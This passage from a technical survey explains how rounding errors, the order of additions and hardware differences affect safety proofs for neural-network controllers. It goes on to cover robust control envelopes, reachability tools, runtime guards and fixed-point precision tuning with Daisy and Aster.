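Multiplying these inequalities by 1, 2 and 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so no violation exists. The multipliers are called a Farkas certificate. The solver may find them by any method, because the checker only has to confirm that none is negative and that the sum is a contradiction. If rounding makes the multipliers invalid, the checker rejects them, which wastes time but never produces a false proof.

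A proof for a ReLU network usually splits into many cases, depending on which neurons output zero, and each case needs a certificate. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that a certificate for d variables needs at most d + 1 inequalities. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time is proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. That paper demonstrates its checker on a worked example and makes no claims about speed.

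Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, combines the two cures. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance that proves that neighbouring trajectories of a system approach each other. The checker evaluates a test function h at the points of a grid, where h must be zero or less throughout the region. If every point of the region lies within τ of a grid point and h has Lipschitz constant K, it is enough that

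h(grid point) ≤ −Kτ for every grid point

The checker treats the stored parameters as exact real numbers, computes polynomial coefficients as exact fractions, and rounds everything else outward. If an inequality fails, the checker issues no certificate, though the metric may still be valid. The systems in this paper have no separate controller, but the same arithmetic would also work for the Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates described earlier.

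### What the closed-loop tools disclose

Users of reachability tools get little information about rounding. Sasaki and colleagues include descriptions of the four tools in the 2026 competition, but none of the descriptions mentions floating-point rounding. JuliaReach's developers describe their plant analysis as sound and based on interval arithmetic, but they don't say this about their network analysis. The descriptions of CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax contain no comparable statement about either analysis.

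CORA's *Manual* (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical results may vary with the installed version of MATLAB, which CORA runs on. CORA's check of whether one set contains another accepts an optional tolerance to counteract floating-point errors. A higher tolerance makes points near the boundary more likely to count as inside. This is convenient for experiments, but a safety proof needs a check that rejects doubtful points.

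The competition results could still be correct despite the lack of information. The tools enclose complicated sets in simpler shapes, which usually adds far more slack than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding error is more likely to affect a verdict when little slack remains. In the competition's unicycle problem, for example, simulations show that the vehicle reaches its target region only at the last moment, so JuliaReach needed high precision to prove that it arrives.

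A tool can also calculate correctly but analyse a different system. immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously, whereas the competition's controllers act at fixed intervals. On the single-pendulum problem, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the property holds. Finite-precision arithmetic causes a similar but usually much smaller mismatch.

### An interval that misses the machine's sum

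Szász and colleagues study the mismatch in a plain sum, and this example adapts theirs. The exact sum of 1, 1, A and −A is 2, where A is 2^24, or 16,777,216. As shown earlier, a 32-bit machine rounds A + 1 to A, and the next larger number it can store is A + 2.

| Order of additions | Machine's result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| ((1 + 1) + A) − A | 2 | [2, 2] |
| ((A + 1) + 1) − A | 0 | [0, 4] |
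| ((A + 1) − A) + 1 | 1 | [1, 3] |
| ((A − A) + 1) + 1 | 2 | [2, 2] |

In the second row, outward rounding turns A + 1 into the interval from A to A + 2. Adding the other 1 gives A + 1 and A + 3, which round outward to A and A + 4. Subtracting A leaves [0, 4].

All four intervals contain the exact sum, and each also contains the machine's result for the same order of additions. The second fact holds in general because rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger. If both numbers in an addition lie within their intervals, the machine's rounded sum can't be less than the sum of the lower ends rounded down, or greater than the sum of the upper ends rounded up.

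The guarantee doesn't extend to other orders of addition. A verifier that adds in the first order gets [2, 2] and proves that the sum is at least 2, but a machine that adds in the second order gets 0. Using exact fractions wouldn't help, because the verifier would still get 2, the correct sum for the exact network.

Szász and colleagues prove that this gap also affects the more advanced methods behind verifiers such as CROWN and DeepZ. These methods track how values depend on each other, but a sum of constants has no dependencies to track, so the methods reduce to interval evaluation or something very similar.

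### Why the verifier can't simply pick a safe order

If the machine always adds in one known order, the verifier can follow it. If the order varies or is unknown, interval evaluation is certain to cover every result only if the verifier computes the lower bound in the order that gives the smallest result and the upper bound in the order that gives the largest. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways.

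Sorting the numbers doesn't reliably find the orders that give the smallest and largest sums. Szász and colleagues give the example of A and three copies of 1.25. Adding from largest to smallest rounds up at every step and gives A + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives 3.75 and then A + 4. Largest to smallest therefore gives the larger result here, although it gives the smallest result for A, 1 and 1. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general, which would mean that no known method can do it efficiently for long sums.

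Some verifiers widen the interval after each operation to allow for the machine's rounding error. Such a verifier can safely use more precision than the machine, but its allowances still depend on the order of operations. For example, a network might add nine ones to a number A so large that the machine rounds A + 1 back to A. If the verifier adds the ones first, only the final addition, which involves A, gets a large allowance, and the lower bound stays above A. A machine that starts with A loses each 1 and returns exactly A, which is below that bound.

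Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on image classifiers they had built to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of additions. They ran the verifiers in ten configurations, including different precisions and both CPUs and GPUs. Every configuration missed at least one precision-dependent behaviour and at least one order-dependent behaviour. Four of the verifiers detected an order-dependent behaviour that the others missed, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because none of the methods guarantees detection.

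Such networks are artificial, so although the experiment shows that the guarantee has a gap, it doesn't show how often ordinary networks are affected. In the example with A, the absolute values add up to about 17 million times the exact sum, which would be extraordinary in a trained controller. Reordering has a tiny effect on most controllers, so it matters only where the margin is also tiny.

### What changes the result on real machines

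A network's designer seldom chooses the order of additions. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that processors handle several numbers at once, in groups whose size depends on the chip. When the program starts, the software also checks the chip's features and chooses among several versions of each routine. The paper cites the documentation of cuDNN, Nvidia's neural-network library, which says that results are not guaranteed to be bit-for-bit identical across GPU designs.

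*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example from a clothing image classifier. For one image, two Intel processors computed a confidence of 0.98742348 for "shirt", and an AMD processor computed 0.98742346. For another image, the Intel processors computed a confidence of 0.50000011 for "shirt", while the AMD processor classified it as "coat". A difference of less than a millionth between the platforms was enough to change the class.

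Schlögl and colleagues found across 75 platforms that differences in results between CPUs came mainly from how they process several numbers at once. On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of algorithm for convolutions, the layers that slide a small set of weights across an image. Some platforms didn't give the same result every time.

Batch size, the number of inputs processed together, can also change a network's output. Szász and colleagues ran one of their classifiers in PyTorch on a GPU, and it classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten. They had designed the network to magnify such differences, so the percentages only show that the batch size changed the calculation. This matters for testing because a controller normally handles one state at a time, while engineers often test thousands of states in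 large batches to save time.

*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) describes small differences between the matrix libraries of Intel, Nvidia and Apple. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models that ran on every platform tested, and found that outputs deviated from the baseline for 0.2% of them on AMD hardware and 0.4% on Intel hardware. Not all of these differences were rounding errors, since one operation appeared to be wrong on one platform. Another operation gave three different outputs over 10,000 runs.

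Some numerically unstable inputs produced infinity on AMD and Intel hardware but NaN, the marker for an invalid number, on Nvidia hardware. Controller code that replaces any command above a limit with the limit would replace infinity but let NaN through unchanged, because checking whether NaN is above the limit returns false.

*The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues in which batch size, GPU count and type, and precision all materially changed a language model's output. A language model feeds each word it produces back into its next calculation, so one changed word can alter all the later text. A feedback controller also acts on the consequences of its earlier outputs, but it usually corrects small deviations.

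Many processors can also fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, rounding once instead of twice. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 2^-12)² − (1 + 2^-11) gives 0 with separate rounding and 2^-24 with a fused operation. The fused result is exact here, but a verifier that models two roundings would predict 0.

Some processors save time by replacing very small results with zero. In 32-bit floating point, this affects only numbers below about 10^-38, which hardly matters for control. In 16-bit floating point, the limit is about 0.00006, and a neuron may compute many products smaller than that.

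Compiler settings can cause several of these changes at once. For example, the "fast math" option of common C compilers lets them reorder additions as if arithmetic were exact. Hardware can also reduce precision without changing the declared number format. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode that shortens the inputs of 32-bit matrix multiplications to 11 significant bits, as in 16-bit floating point.

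### A bound that holds for any order

Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the environment, because the problem would otherwise take too much computation to solve. This is plausible if the verifier has to find the narrowest interval that covers the results of every order of additions. But a safety proof only needs an interval narrow enough, and the worst-case bound g_n derived earlier holds for every order at a given precision.

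In the example with 1, 1, A and −A, no number goes through more than three additions, and the absolute values add up to slightly more than 2^25. The bound on the error is therefore

g₃ × (1 + 1 + A + A) ≈ 6

This places the machine's result between −4 and 8. The interval contains every possible result but is much wider than necessary, since the machine can only get 0, 1 or 2. A verifier using this bound could not prove that the sum is at least 0, although this is true for every order.

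The bound can also be almost exact. For the sum of A and nine ones, it is 9.00001, and a machine that starts with A is off by exactly 9. A noticeably smaller bound based only on the number of terms and their absolute values would therefore be wrong for some orders of addition.

For an ordinary controller, the looseness of the bound may not matter. For a neuron with 64 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 100, the 32-bit rounding bound is about 0.0004. Bhattacharjee and colleagues transfer a proof to a 32-bit network with 513 weights that handles Roman numerals, using a bound that holds for any order of addition. They checked all 3,999 permitted inputs and found that the margin was 57 times the rounding bound. The network isn't a controller, and most controllers have far too many possible inputs to check one by one, but their margins can be compared with the bound in the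 same way.

*TAO* uses both worst-case bounds and measured errors to check whether someone else's computer ran a network correctly. The worst-case bounds apply to any hardware that follows the floating-point standard. The thresholds from measured errors are tighter and useful for catching a dishonest operator, but they are based on percentiles of past results, so a safety proof can rely only on the worst-case bounds.

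### What a deployment has to fix and record

A bound that holds for any order of operations still makes assumptions about the arithmetic. The table lists common changes to a deployment and whether a bound calculated for the declared precision still holds after each one.

| Change | Does the bound still hold? |
|---|---|
| Additions in a different order | Yes |
| Fused multiplication and addition | Yes |
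| Running total kept in more bits | Yes |
| Inputs or running total shortened to fewer bits | No, u has to be larger |
| Very small results replaced with zero | Only with an extra error term |
| Different software for tanh or sigmoid | Only if the new software's error is within the old limit |
| Different algorithm for convolutions | Not necessarily |

Convolutions are an exception because some fast algorithms combine inputs with each other and weights with each other before multiplying, rather than just reordering the same products. The result is the same in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors differ and need a separate bound. This doesn't affect small controllers with only fully connected layers, but it could affect a drone that steers by camera.

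An engineer who relies on the bound therefore has to keep the same number format at every stage, rounding mode, treatment of very small numbers, algorithm for each layer and software for activation functions. The processor, batch size and library version can change only if those settings stay the same.

An engineer who wants tighter bounds can fix the order of additions as well and have the verifier follow it. This is much easier on a microcontroller that runs a single compiled program than on a GPU. The order is part of the program's machine code, so it stays the same until someone recompiles the program or replaces a library. On other hardware, the order may be hard to find out. *TAO* mentions a tool, FPRev, that infers it by running calculations and examining the results.

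Software can also make results reproducible. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* credits Demmel and Nguyen with methods that use extra arithmetic to give the same sum, to the last bit, on parallel hardware. According to *TAO*, libraries of reproducible operations take considerable engineering effort and run more slowly.

Using 8-bit integers removes the variation, provided that the sums don't overflow or clip. In the paper on ARM processors, quantisation makes results independent of the chosen routine in this way. The conversions between layers still need to be checked separately, because many 8-bit networks rescale their sums in floating point. *The Integer Alibi* investigates differences between routines in 8-bit language models.

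*Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's account of Android's neural-network software, points out that auditors need to be able to replay the decisions of a car's control system exactly. Even in the best case, this requires recording every driver version and testing each deployment for reproducibility.

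## How can a safety proof be made to tolerate rounding?

A safety proof can allow for rounding in advance. The designer chooses an error bound δ and splits the work into two proofs:

1. The closed loop stays safe even if, in every cycle, the controller's output is anywhere within δ of the exact network's output f(x).
2. The code's output r(x) always lies within δ of f(x).

Together, the two proofs show that the deployed loop is safe, because the safety proof allows for any output the code can produce. The safety proof is done in real arithmetic, so it can use the plant's equations of motion and ordinary verifiers for exact networks. The proof about the code doesn't involve the plant.

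A larger δ makes the error bound easier to prove and permits lower-precision arithmetic, which takes fewer computing resources, but it makes safety harder to prove because every state needs more margin. The safety proof doesn't depend on what causes the error or whether the error is the same every time. If parallel hardware gives different outputs for the same input, the proof covers all of them as long as each output's error is at most δ.

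### A game between the controller and the errors

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert work out the safety proof for unlimited time by extending VerSAILLE, the method that links a proved control envelope to a given network. They describe the closed loop as a game between two players, Demon and Angel. The names come from differential game logic, an extension of differential dynamic logic, and are slightly confusing here because Demon is the player who tries to keep the system safe. Each cycle has four moves:

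1. Angel adds a bounded error to the sensor reading.
2. Demon picks an action that the envelope permits for this reading.
3. Angel adds a bounded error to the action.
4. The plant moves according to its equations, and Angel decides when the next cycle starts, within the limit of T seconds.

The sensor error affects only what the controller reads, not the plant's true state. The error in the action can represent rounding, an inaccurate motor or both. If both occur, δ must cover their sum. For example, if δ is 0.25 and the motor alone can be off by 0.2, only 0.05 is left for rounding.

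Demon wins if the system stays safe for however many cycles Angel plays. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert call an envelope robust if Demon has a winning strategy, meaning a way of choosing actions that keeps the system safe under every possible sequence of errors. A proof that holds for the worst errors also holds for ordinary rounding errors, which no opponent chooses.

### Does the envelope contain a tolerant action?

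No general procedure can decide every question in differential game logic. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert therefore replace the game with a condition on a single cycle. If only the action has an error, the condition is as follows:

for every state x in the invariant, there is an action a such that the envelope permits every action a′ with |a′ − a| ≤ δ

In symbols, with Inv for the invariant and P(x, a′) for "the envelope permits a′ in state x":

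∀x ∈ Inv ∃a ∀a′: |a′ − a| ≤ δ ⇒ P(x, a′)

This envelope test is enough because the original safety proof covers every action that the envelope permits. Whatever error Angel adds, the plant receives a permitted action, so it ends the cycle inside the invariant, and the same argument applies to the next cycle. The original proof has already dealt with the differential equations, so they don't appear in the test, which is a formula in real arithmetic that a computer can always decide in principle.

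For the corridor robot at the wall, the test requires a + δ ≤ 0. If the robot can only move forward, it also needs a − δ ≥ 0, and both conditions cannot hold if δ is above zero. If it can reverse at up to 10, the second condition becomes a − δ ≥ −10, so δ can be at most half the top speed, the limit mentioned earlier.

If δ is zero, the test checks only whether the envelope permits at least one action in every state. This is still worth checking, since an envelope is useless in any state where it permits no action.

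With sensor errors, the test has to distinguish the true state x from the reading x̂:

for every state x in the invariant and every possible reading x̂, there is an action a that the envelope permits for x̂, such that it permits every a′ within δ of a for x

In this version, the choice of a may depend on the true state as well as the reading, although a real controller has only the reading. An envelope can therefore pass even if no real controller could use it safely. Suppose the corridor has a second wall and is only 0.2 wide, the sensor can be off by 0.1, the velocity can be off by 0.05, and a cycle lasts one second. A reading of 0.1 could come from a robot touching either wall. At one wall the velocity must be at most −0.05, and at the other it must be at least 0.05. The envelope passes because a suitable velocity exists in each case, but a controller that receives only the current reading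 can't satisfy both requirements.

### Does the network always choose one?

A good action in every state is not enough if the network picks a different one. The network test therefore replaces "there is an action" with the action that the exact network f actually chooses:

for every state x in the invariant, every possible reading x̂ and every a′ with |a′ − f(x̂)| ≤ δ, the envelope permits a′ for x

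Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove that any network passing this test keeps the system safe for unlimited time under the stated errors. In the game, the network's actions form a winning strategy for Demon.

Existing verifiers can check the condition if the error becomes an extra input. For the corridor robot without sensor errors, the main part of the question is whether

p ≥ 0 and −δ ≤ ε ≤ δ ⇒ p − T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0

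If f is a ReLU network, adding ε to its output doesn't introduce a new kind of function, so the verifier needs no new method. If the condition fails, the verifier can return a specific distance p and error ε for an engineer to examine.

It makes sense to run the envelope test first. If only the action has an error, a network that passes the network test outputs a tolerant action in every state. So if the envelope has a state with no tolerant action, no network can pass. The envelope test is also much easier to analyse because it doesn't involve the network's thousands of weights. Without it, an engineer whose network test fails doesn't know whether to change the network or the envelope.

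### When a failed envelope test is a false alarm

An envelope that fails the test may still be robust, because the invariant can contain states that the closed loop never reaches. For example, the original cruise-control envelope fails for every δ above zero because, at the edge of its invariant, the gap is s²/200 and only braking at exactly 100 avoids a collision.

But suppose the car always starts with a gap of more than s²/196, which is enough to stop with a braking of 98. If the error is at most 1, a command of 99 produces braking between 98 and 100. The gap then stays above s²/196 while it is closing, so the car never reaches the edge where the test fails. At a closing speed of 20, the car needs a starting gap of more than about 2.04 instead of 2. Repeating the test with this smaller set of states as the invariant would remove the false alarm.

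If the system may start anywhere in the invariant, a state that fails the test is a possible starting state, so the failure can't be dismissed as unreachable. According to Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, many proofs in differential dynamic logic are of this kind, because they are meant to rest on the weakest possible assumptions. Even then, failing the test means only that an error can lead to an action the envelope forbids, and the envelope may forbid actions that are physically safe.

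### The repaired robot

The original formula for the corridor robot, v = 10 − 100/(p + 10), has no margin at the wall. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert repair it by letting the robot reverse and lowering every velocity by 0.5:

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10)

They allow an error of up to 0.25 in the measured distance and another 0.25 in the velocity, with T = 1. The dangerous case is a reading that is too high, which makes the robot drive too fast, combined with a velocity error in the same direction. The highest possible velocity at distance p is then

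9.5 − 100/(p + 0.25 + 10) + 0.25

At the wall, this comes to 9.5 − 9.756 + 0.25, or about −0.006, so the robot still moves away from the wall.

| True distance p | Velocity without errors | Highest velocity with errors | Smallest possible next distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.59 | 8.84 | 91.2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.006 | 0.006 |

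The smallest possible next distance is 0.006 at the wall and increases with p, so the robot never hits the wall. Lowering the velocity by 0.5 is just enough to ensure this. Near the wall, the sensor error changes the velocity by up to 0.244 and the output error changes it by up to 0.25, which leaves 0.006 of the 0.5. If both errors have the same limit, that limit can be no higher than about 0.253.

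The repair reduces performance somewhat. Without errors, the robot now stops about 0.53 from the wall instead of getting ever closer to it. With errors, it can end up anywhere between about 0.006 and 1.06 from the wall.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the formula safe with one wall and with two walls 100 apart. They proved each case with output errors alone and with both kinds of error. The result covers any implementation whose output stays within 0.25 of the formula's for distances from 0 to 100. The 32-bit fixed-point version has an error of only 0.00000537, so the code can use far fewer bits.

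### Cruise control and aircraft advisories

The robot's formula is simple enough to check by hand, but the same tests also work for trained networks. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert applied them to four networks. Two are cruise controllers with 256 ReLU neurons each. One outputs an acceleration, and the other chooses between full braking, zero relative acceleration and full acceleration. The remaining two networks, with 270 neurons each, are the vertical collision-avoidance networks discussed earlier, for use after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend".

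| Network | Verification time without error | Verification time with error |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous output | 2.02 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.92 minutes | 27.45 minutes |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.75 minutes | 19.1 minutes |

All four networks passed. Continuous cruise control needed the revised envelope mentioned earlier, and its network passed with δ = 1.0, which is 1% of the maximum braking in the published example. This is ample for rounding error but leaves little room for inaccurate brakes.

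Verifying this network took 4.6 times as long as it did without the error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert suggest that the new condition is logically more complicated, so their tool sends more queries to the underlying verifier. For the other networks, verification took between 2% and 45% longer. These times, measured on an ordinary desktop processor, cover only the check of the network and not the proofs of the envelopes. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert did those proofs interactively in KeYmaera X, which may well take longer than all the computation.

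The three-action cruise controller passed with δ = 0.01, so errors of this size can change its action only where the change is safe. The separate envelope test was unnecessary here, because a network can pass only if the envelope contains tolerant actions. The same reasoning applies to the aircraft envelope, which needed no revision, but only in the situations the two networks handle.

These proofs cover the whole invariant, which is usually harder than proving a property near a single input. They also depend on nnenum, an existing verifier for exact ReLU networks, and δ doesn't account for nnenum's own rounding errors.

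Writing a tolerant envelope by hand requires an expert. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) studies how to generate envelopes for systems described as two-player games. This work could eventually make revisions like the one for cruise control unnecessary.

### Proofs for a limited time

Reachability analysis requires less expert work because it needs neither an envelope nor an invariant, but its guarantee holds only for a fixed time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) introduces Nexus, a tool that includes rounding error in the analysis. T S and colleagues also describe Nexus in their paper on precision-aware safety.

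Nexus builds on an existing reachability tool, POLAR-Express, which represents a set of values as a polynomial plus an interval. The polynomial records approximately how the values depend on the starting state, and the interval covers the approximation error. At every control step, Nexus widens the interval for the network's output by δ on each side:

[l, u] becomes [l − δ, u + δ]

The tool then computes every state the plant can reach with any output in the wider range and starts the next step from that set. The final result therefore allows for a different error at each step.

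One example is an inverted pendulum on a cart, whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The cart starts between 0.1 and 0.11 from its reference position, with everything else at zero. The cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity must all stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second, or 20 control steps. Nexus proved that they do, with δ = 0.00001. The angular velocity comes closest to its limit, reaching at most 0.12 in absolute value.

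The analysis also gives a range for each of the four variables. The proof about the code needs these ranges because it must show that the rounding error stays below δ for every input the network can receive during that second.

T S and colleagues tested 12 benchmark systems with two error bounds.

| Systems | δ = 0.00001 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Four pendulum systems; cruise control with 3, 5 and 7 hidden layers | Safe | Safe |
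| Mountain car | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unicycle; cruise control with 10 hidden layers | Analysis failed | Analysis failed |
| Airplane; rotational actuator | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Eight systems were proved safe with the smaller error, and all but one of them with the larger error. The exception was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. So the choice of δ can decide whether a proof succeeds. But T S and colleagues give no trajectory in which rounding makes the car fail, and a real implementation may never produce errors as large as 0.001.

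The results for the four systems in the last two rows show little about the effect of rounding. For the unicycle and the largest cruise controller, the computed sets became too large to prove anything. The airplane and the actuator got the same verdict under both error bounds, and T S and colleagues don't report a run without error, so these two may be unsafe even in exact arithmetic.

Computed sets can also grow much faster than the actual errors, as in the earlier example where separate bounds for the plant and the controller gave 318 instead of 0.1. More sophisticated tools account for some of the controller's corrections, but a larger δ still leaves less room for the overestimate that remains.

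Where Nexus completed both the safety proof and the code, it took between 3 and 66 seconds. The proofs are easier because they cover only a short period of the system's operation. Even the forward-only robot, which fails the envelope test, could pass a reachability analysis of a few cycles if it starts far enough from the wall.

### Guarding the controller while it runs

Some networks fail these tests, and others are too large to analyse. An engineer can then leave the network unproved and check each of its actions before it reaches the plant. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a tool that turns a proved envelope into a program that does this. The program repeats the following steps:

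1. Read the state from the sensors.
2. Run the untrusted controller.
3. Check whether the envelope permits the controller's action, and replace it with a proved fallback action if it doesn't.
4. Send the action to the plant.
5. Read the next state and check that the plant has moved as the model predicts. If it hasn't, signal an error.

The corridor robot in the earlier examples comes from this work. With V for the robot's top speed, the essential part of the check on its velocity is

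(p ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0

The fallback is to stop. This envelope is stricter than the later one because it lets the robot drive only if there is room for a whole cycle at top speed. With T = 1 and V = 10, the guard stops a robot at a distance of 5 even if the controller outputs a speed of only 1.

The guard also rounds, but it does so safely by using interval arithmetic. Suppose it computes that the distance p lies between 9.99 and 10.01. This interval doesn't establish whether p is at least 10, so the guard stops the robot. Because the proof permits this fallback at any time, an uncertain comparison can cause an unnecessary stop but can't let a forbidden action through.

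Bohrer and colleagues proved each step from the model of the robot to the machine code of the guard, using three theorem provers and a verified compiler. They then ran that code on a commercially available robot. The guarantee still assumes that the core software of two of the provers, about 12,000 lines in total, is correct. It also assumes that a small handwritten parser and the arithmetic solver work correctly, and that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the guard's memory.

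According to Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, VeriPhy gives guarantees around the controller, not of the controller itself. If the network often outputs forbidden actions, the machine stays safe but spends much of its time on the fallback. This may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and wait, but an aircraft has no equally simple safe action.

A guard and a proof about the network can also complement each other. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's Mosaic procedure can list every region of states in which a network violates its envelope. Engineers can use this list to retrain the network or design a fallback for those regions. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, apply the same logic and monitoring method to a neural-network car controller.

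A guard does not repair an envelope that has no tolerant action. If the motor still creeps forward at a command of 0, sending that command at the wall is unsafe, but it is the command the guard would send. The guard's check on the plant's motion may detect the creep, but perhaps only after the robot has touched the wall. The envelope test is therefore useful even if nobody intends to verify the network. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page on VeriPhy, describes follow-up work that uses hybrid games to make this kind of guard more robust.

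## How is controller code produced that stays within the allowed error?

Once the safety proof has established a tolerable error δ, the controller code's output must always stay within δ of the exact network's. For fixed-point code, this requires choosing how many integer and fractional bits to give each variable.

The simplest choice is to give every variable the same word length, but then if one operation needs an extra bit, every variable gets one. Mixed precision avoids this by giving variables different word lengths. It helps mainly on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, because an 18-bit multiplier takes up less of the chip than a 32-bit one. Shrinking a variable from 32 bits to 31 has no benefit on a microcontroller that works with 32-bit words.

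### Where the input ranges come from

How many integer and fractional bits to use depends on which inputs the network can receive. Suppose a car's closing speed never exceeds 7.9 in simulation, so the engineer chooses a format with three integer bits and a sign bit, which covers −8 to just under 8. If the speed reaches 8.1 in some rare situation, it can wrap round to −7.9, and the controller acts as if the car ahead were pulling away. Simulation can't rule out such a state, so the range has to come from a proof. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert criticise POPiX, a tool that chooses fixed-point formats, for relying on ranges from test runs.

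Nexus takes each state variable's range from its reachability analysis, using the lowest and highest values across all the computed sets. In the pendulum example, T S and colleagues obtained 0.07 to 0.11 for the cart's position, −0.05 to 0.05 for its velocity, −0.01 to 0 for the pendulum's angle and −0.12 to 0.02 for its angular velocity. All these values lie between −1 and 1, so the inputs need no integer bits apart from the sign. For a guarantee over unlimited time, the range must contain the whole invariant. The corridor robot's range is 0 to 100, and the robot never leaves it if it starts there. If the sensors have errors too, the code must also handle readings slightly outside the range of true states.

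The ranges and the error bound δ each hold only if the other does, so they are proved together, one control cycle at a time. The starting state lies within the range, so the first output is within δ of the exact one. The safety proof covers any such output, so the next state also lies within the range, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

### Daisy's search

Even a program with ten variables and 17 possible word lengths for each has about two trillion combinations, too many to try. Darulova, Horn and Sharma (2017), in *Sound Mixed-Precision Optimization with Rewriting*, introduced the search method that the tool Daisy now uses. The user supplies the formula, the input ranges and the permitted error. For fixed-point code, Daisy then works as follows:

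1. Calculate the range of every intermediate value.
2. Start with a short word length for all variables and increase it until the proved error bound is at most δ.
3. Lower the word length of a group of variables and recalculate the bound. If it exceeds δ, divide the group and try smaller groups.
4. Among the combinations that pass, choose the one with the smallest estimated chip area.

Daisy calculates the error bound with interval or affine arithmetic, so every combination it accepts meets the limit for all inputs in the range. The search may miss the most efficient combination because it stops when none of the reductions it tries meets the limit.

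Daisy can also rearrange a formula before the search. Darulova and colleagues used this to reduce the error of a short controller formula by 30% without adding any operations, which leaves more room for low precision. But rearranging takes extra computing time, so it is hard to use on large programs. *Daisy*, a 2018 paper on the tool, lists other ways to tighten the bound, such as dividing the input range into smaller pieces.

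Other tuners estimate the error by running the program on sample inputs. *Cost of Soundness in Mixed-Precision Tuning* (Isychev and Lohar, 2025) compared both approaches on 100 small floating-point programs, none of them neural networks. Programs tuned by sampling sometimes exceeded the permitted error, by up to nine orders of magnitude. The tools with proved bounds were overly conservative when used alone, especially if the permitted error was small. But Daisy combined with Regina, a tool that repeatedly calls Daisy to optimise the program, gave the best overall results on two-thirds of the programs, so a guarantee doesn't always make code slower.

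### Aster's optimisation problem

Daisy recalculates the error of the whole program for every combination of formats it tries, which takes hours for a network with thousands of weights. Aster, which Lohar and colleagues built for neural networks, instead treats the choice of formats as one optimisation problem. It accepts fully connected networks with ReLU or linear activation functions.

Lohar explains the method with the two-layer network worked through earlier. Aster first uses interval arithmetic to find the integer bits. It then has to choose the fractional bits for four results: the dot products in each layer (d₁ and d₂) and the sums after adding the constants (b₁ and b₂). If the inputs are exact and the permitted error is 0.1, the error constraint is

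0.3 × (2^-d₁ + 2^-b₁) + 2^-d₂ + 2^-b₂ ≤ 0.1

The factor 0.3 is the second layer's norm. A further constraint requires every value, including its rounding error, to fit the chosen integer bits. Among the formats that meet both constraints, Aster looks for the lowest cost, which for 8-bit weights is

32d₁ + max(d₁, b₁) + b₁ + 16d₂ + max(d₂, b₂) + b₂

The 32 comes from two inputs, two neurons and 8 bits per weight, and the 16 from two inputs and one neuron. If each result may have between 4 and 8 fractional bits, the main options are as follows:

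| Choice | d₁ | b₁ | d₂ | b₂ | Error bound | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits everywhere | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.163 | 208 |
| 5 bits everywhere | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.081 | 260 |
| Cheapest valid choice | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 0.098 | 216 |

Using 4 bits for every operation is too inaccurate. The most efficient choice within the allowed error keeps the dot products at 4 bits and uses more bits only for the additions, where they add much less overhead.

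Solvers for large problems of this type need linear constraints, and 2^-d is not linear in the number of bits d. Aster therefore has a yes-or-no variable for each possible number of bits and requires exactly one "yes" per result. The error is then a sum of these variables, each multiplied by a constant such as 1/16 or 1/32. To keep the problem small, Aster uses the same format for all dot products in a layer.

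The solution gives the format of each finished dot product, but the products inside it need a few more fractional bits. For a dot product of n terms, Aster adds ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 bits. A neuron with 64 inputs therefore sums its products with seven extra bits and shortens only the total, so the dot product contributes a single error of at most 2^-d.

The usual solver tolerance of about 10^-6 is too coarse here, because rounding errors in 32-bit fixed-point code can be around 10^-9. Lohar therefore chose SCIP, a solver whose tolerance she could set to 10^-15.

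### How the two tools compare

Lohar tested Aster on 18 neural-network controllers and compared it with Daisy, which could use at most 32 bits per variable. The table shows results for four of the controllers with a permitted error of 0.001. Latency is the number of clock cycles that the FPGA compiler predicts for one evaluation of the network.

| Controller | Parameters | Latency with Daisy | Latency with Aster | Time to choose formats with Daisy | Time with Aster |
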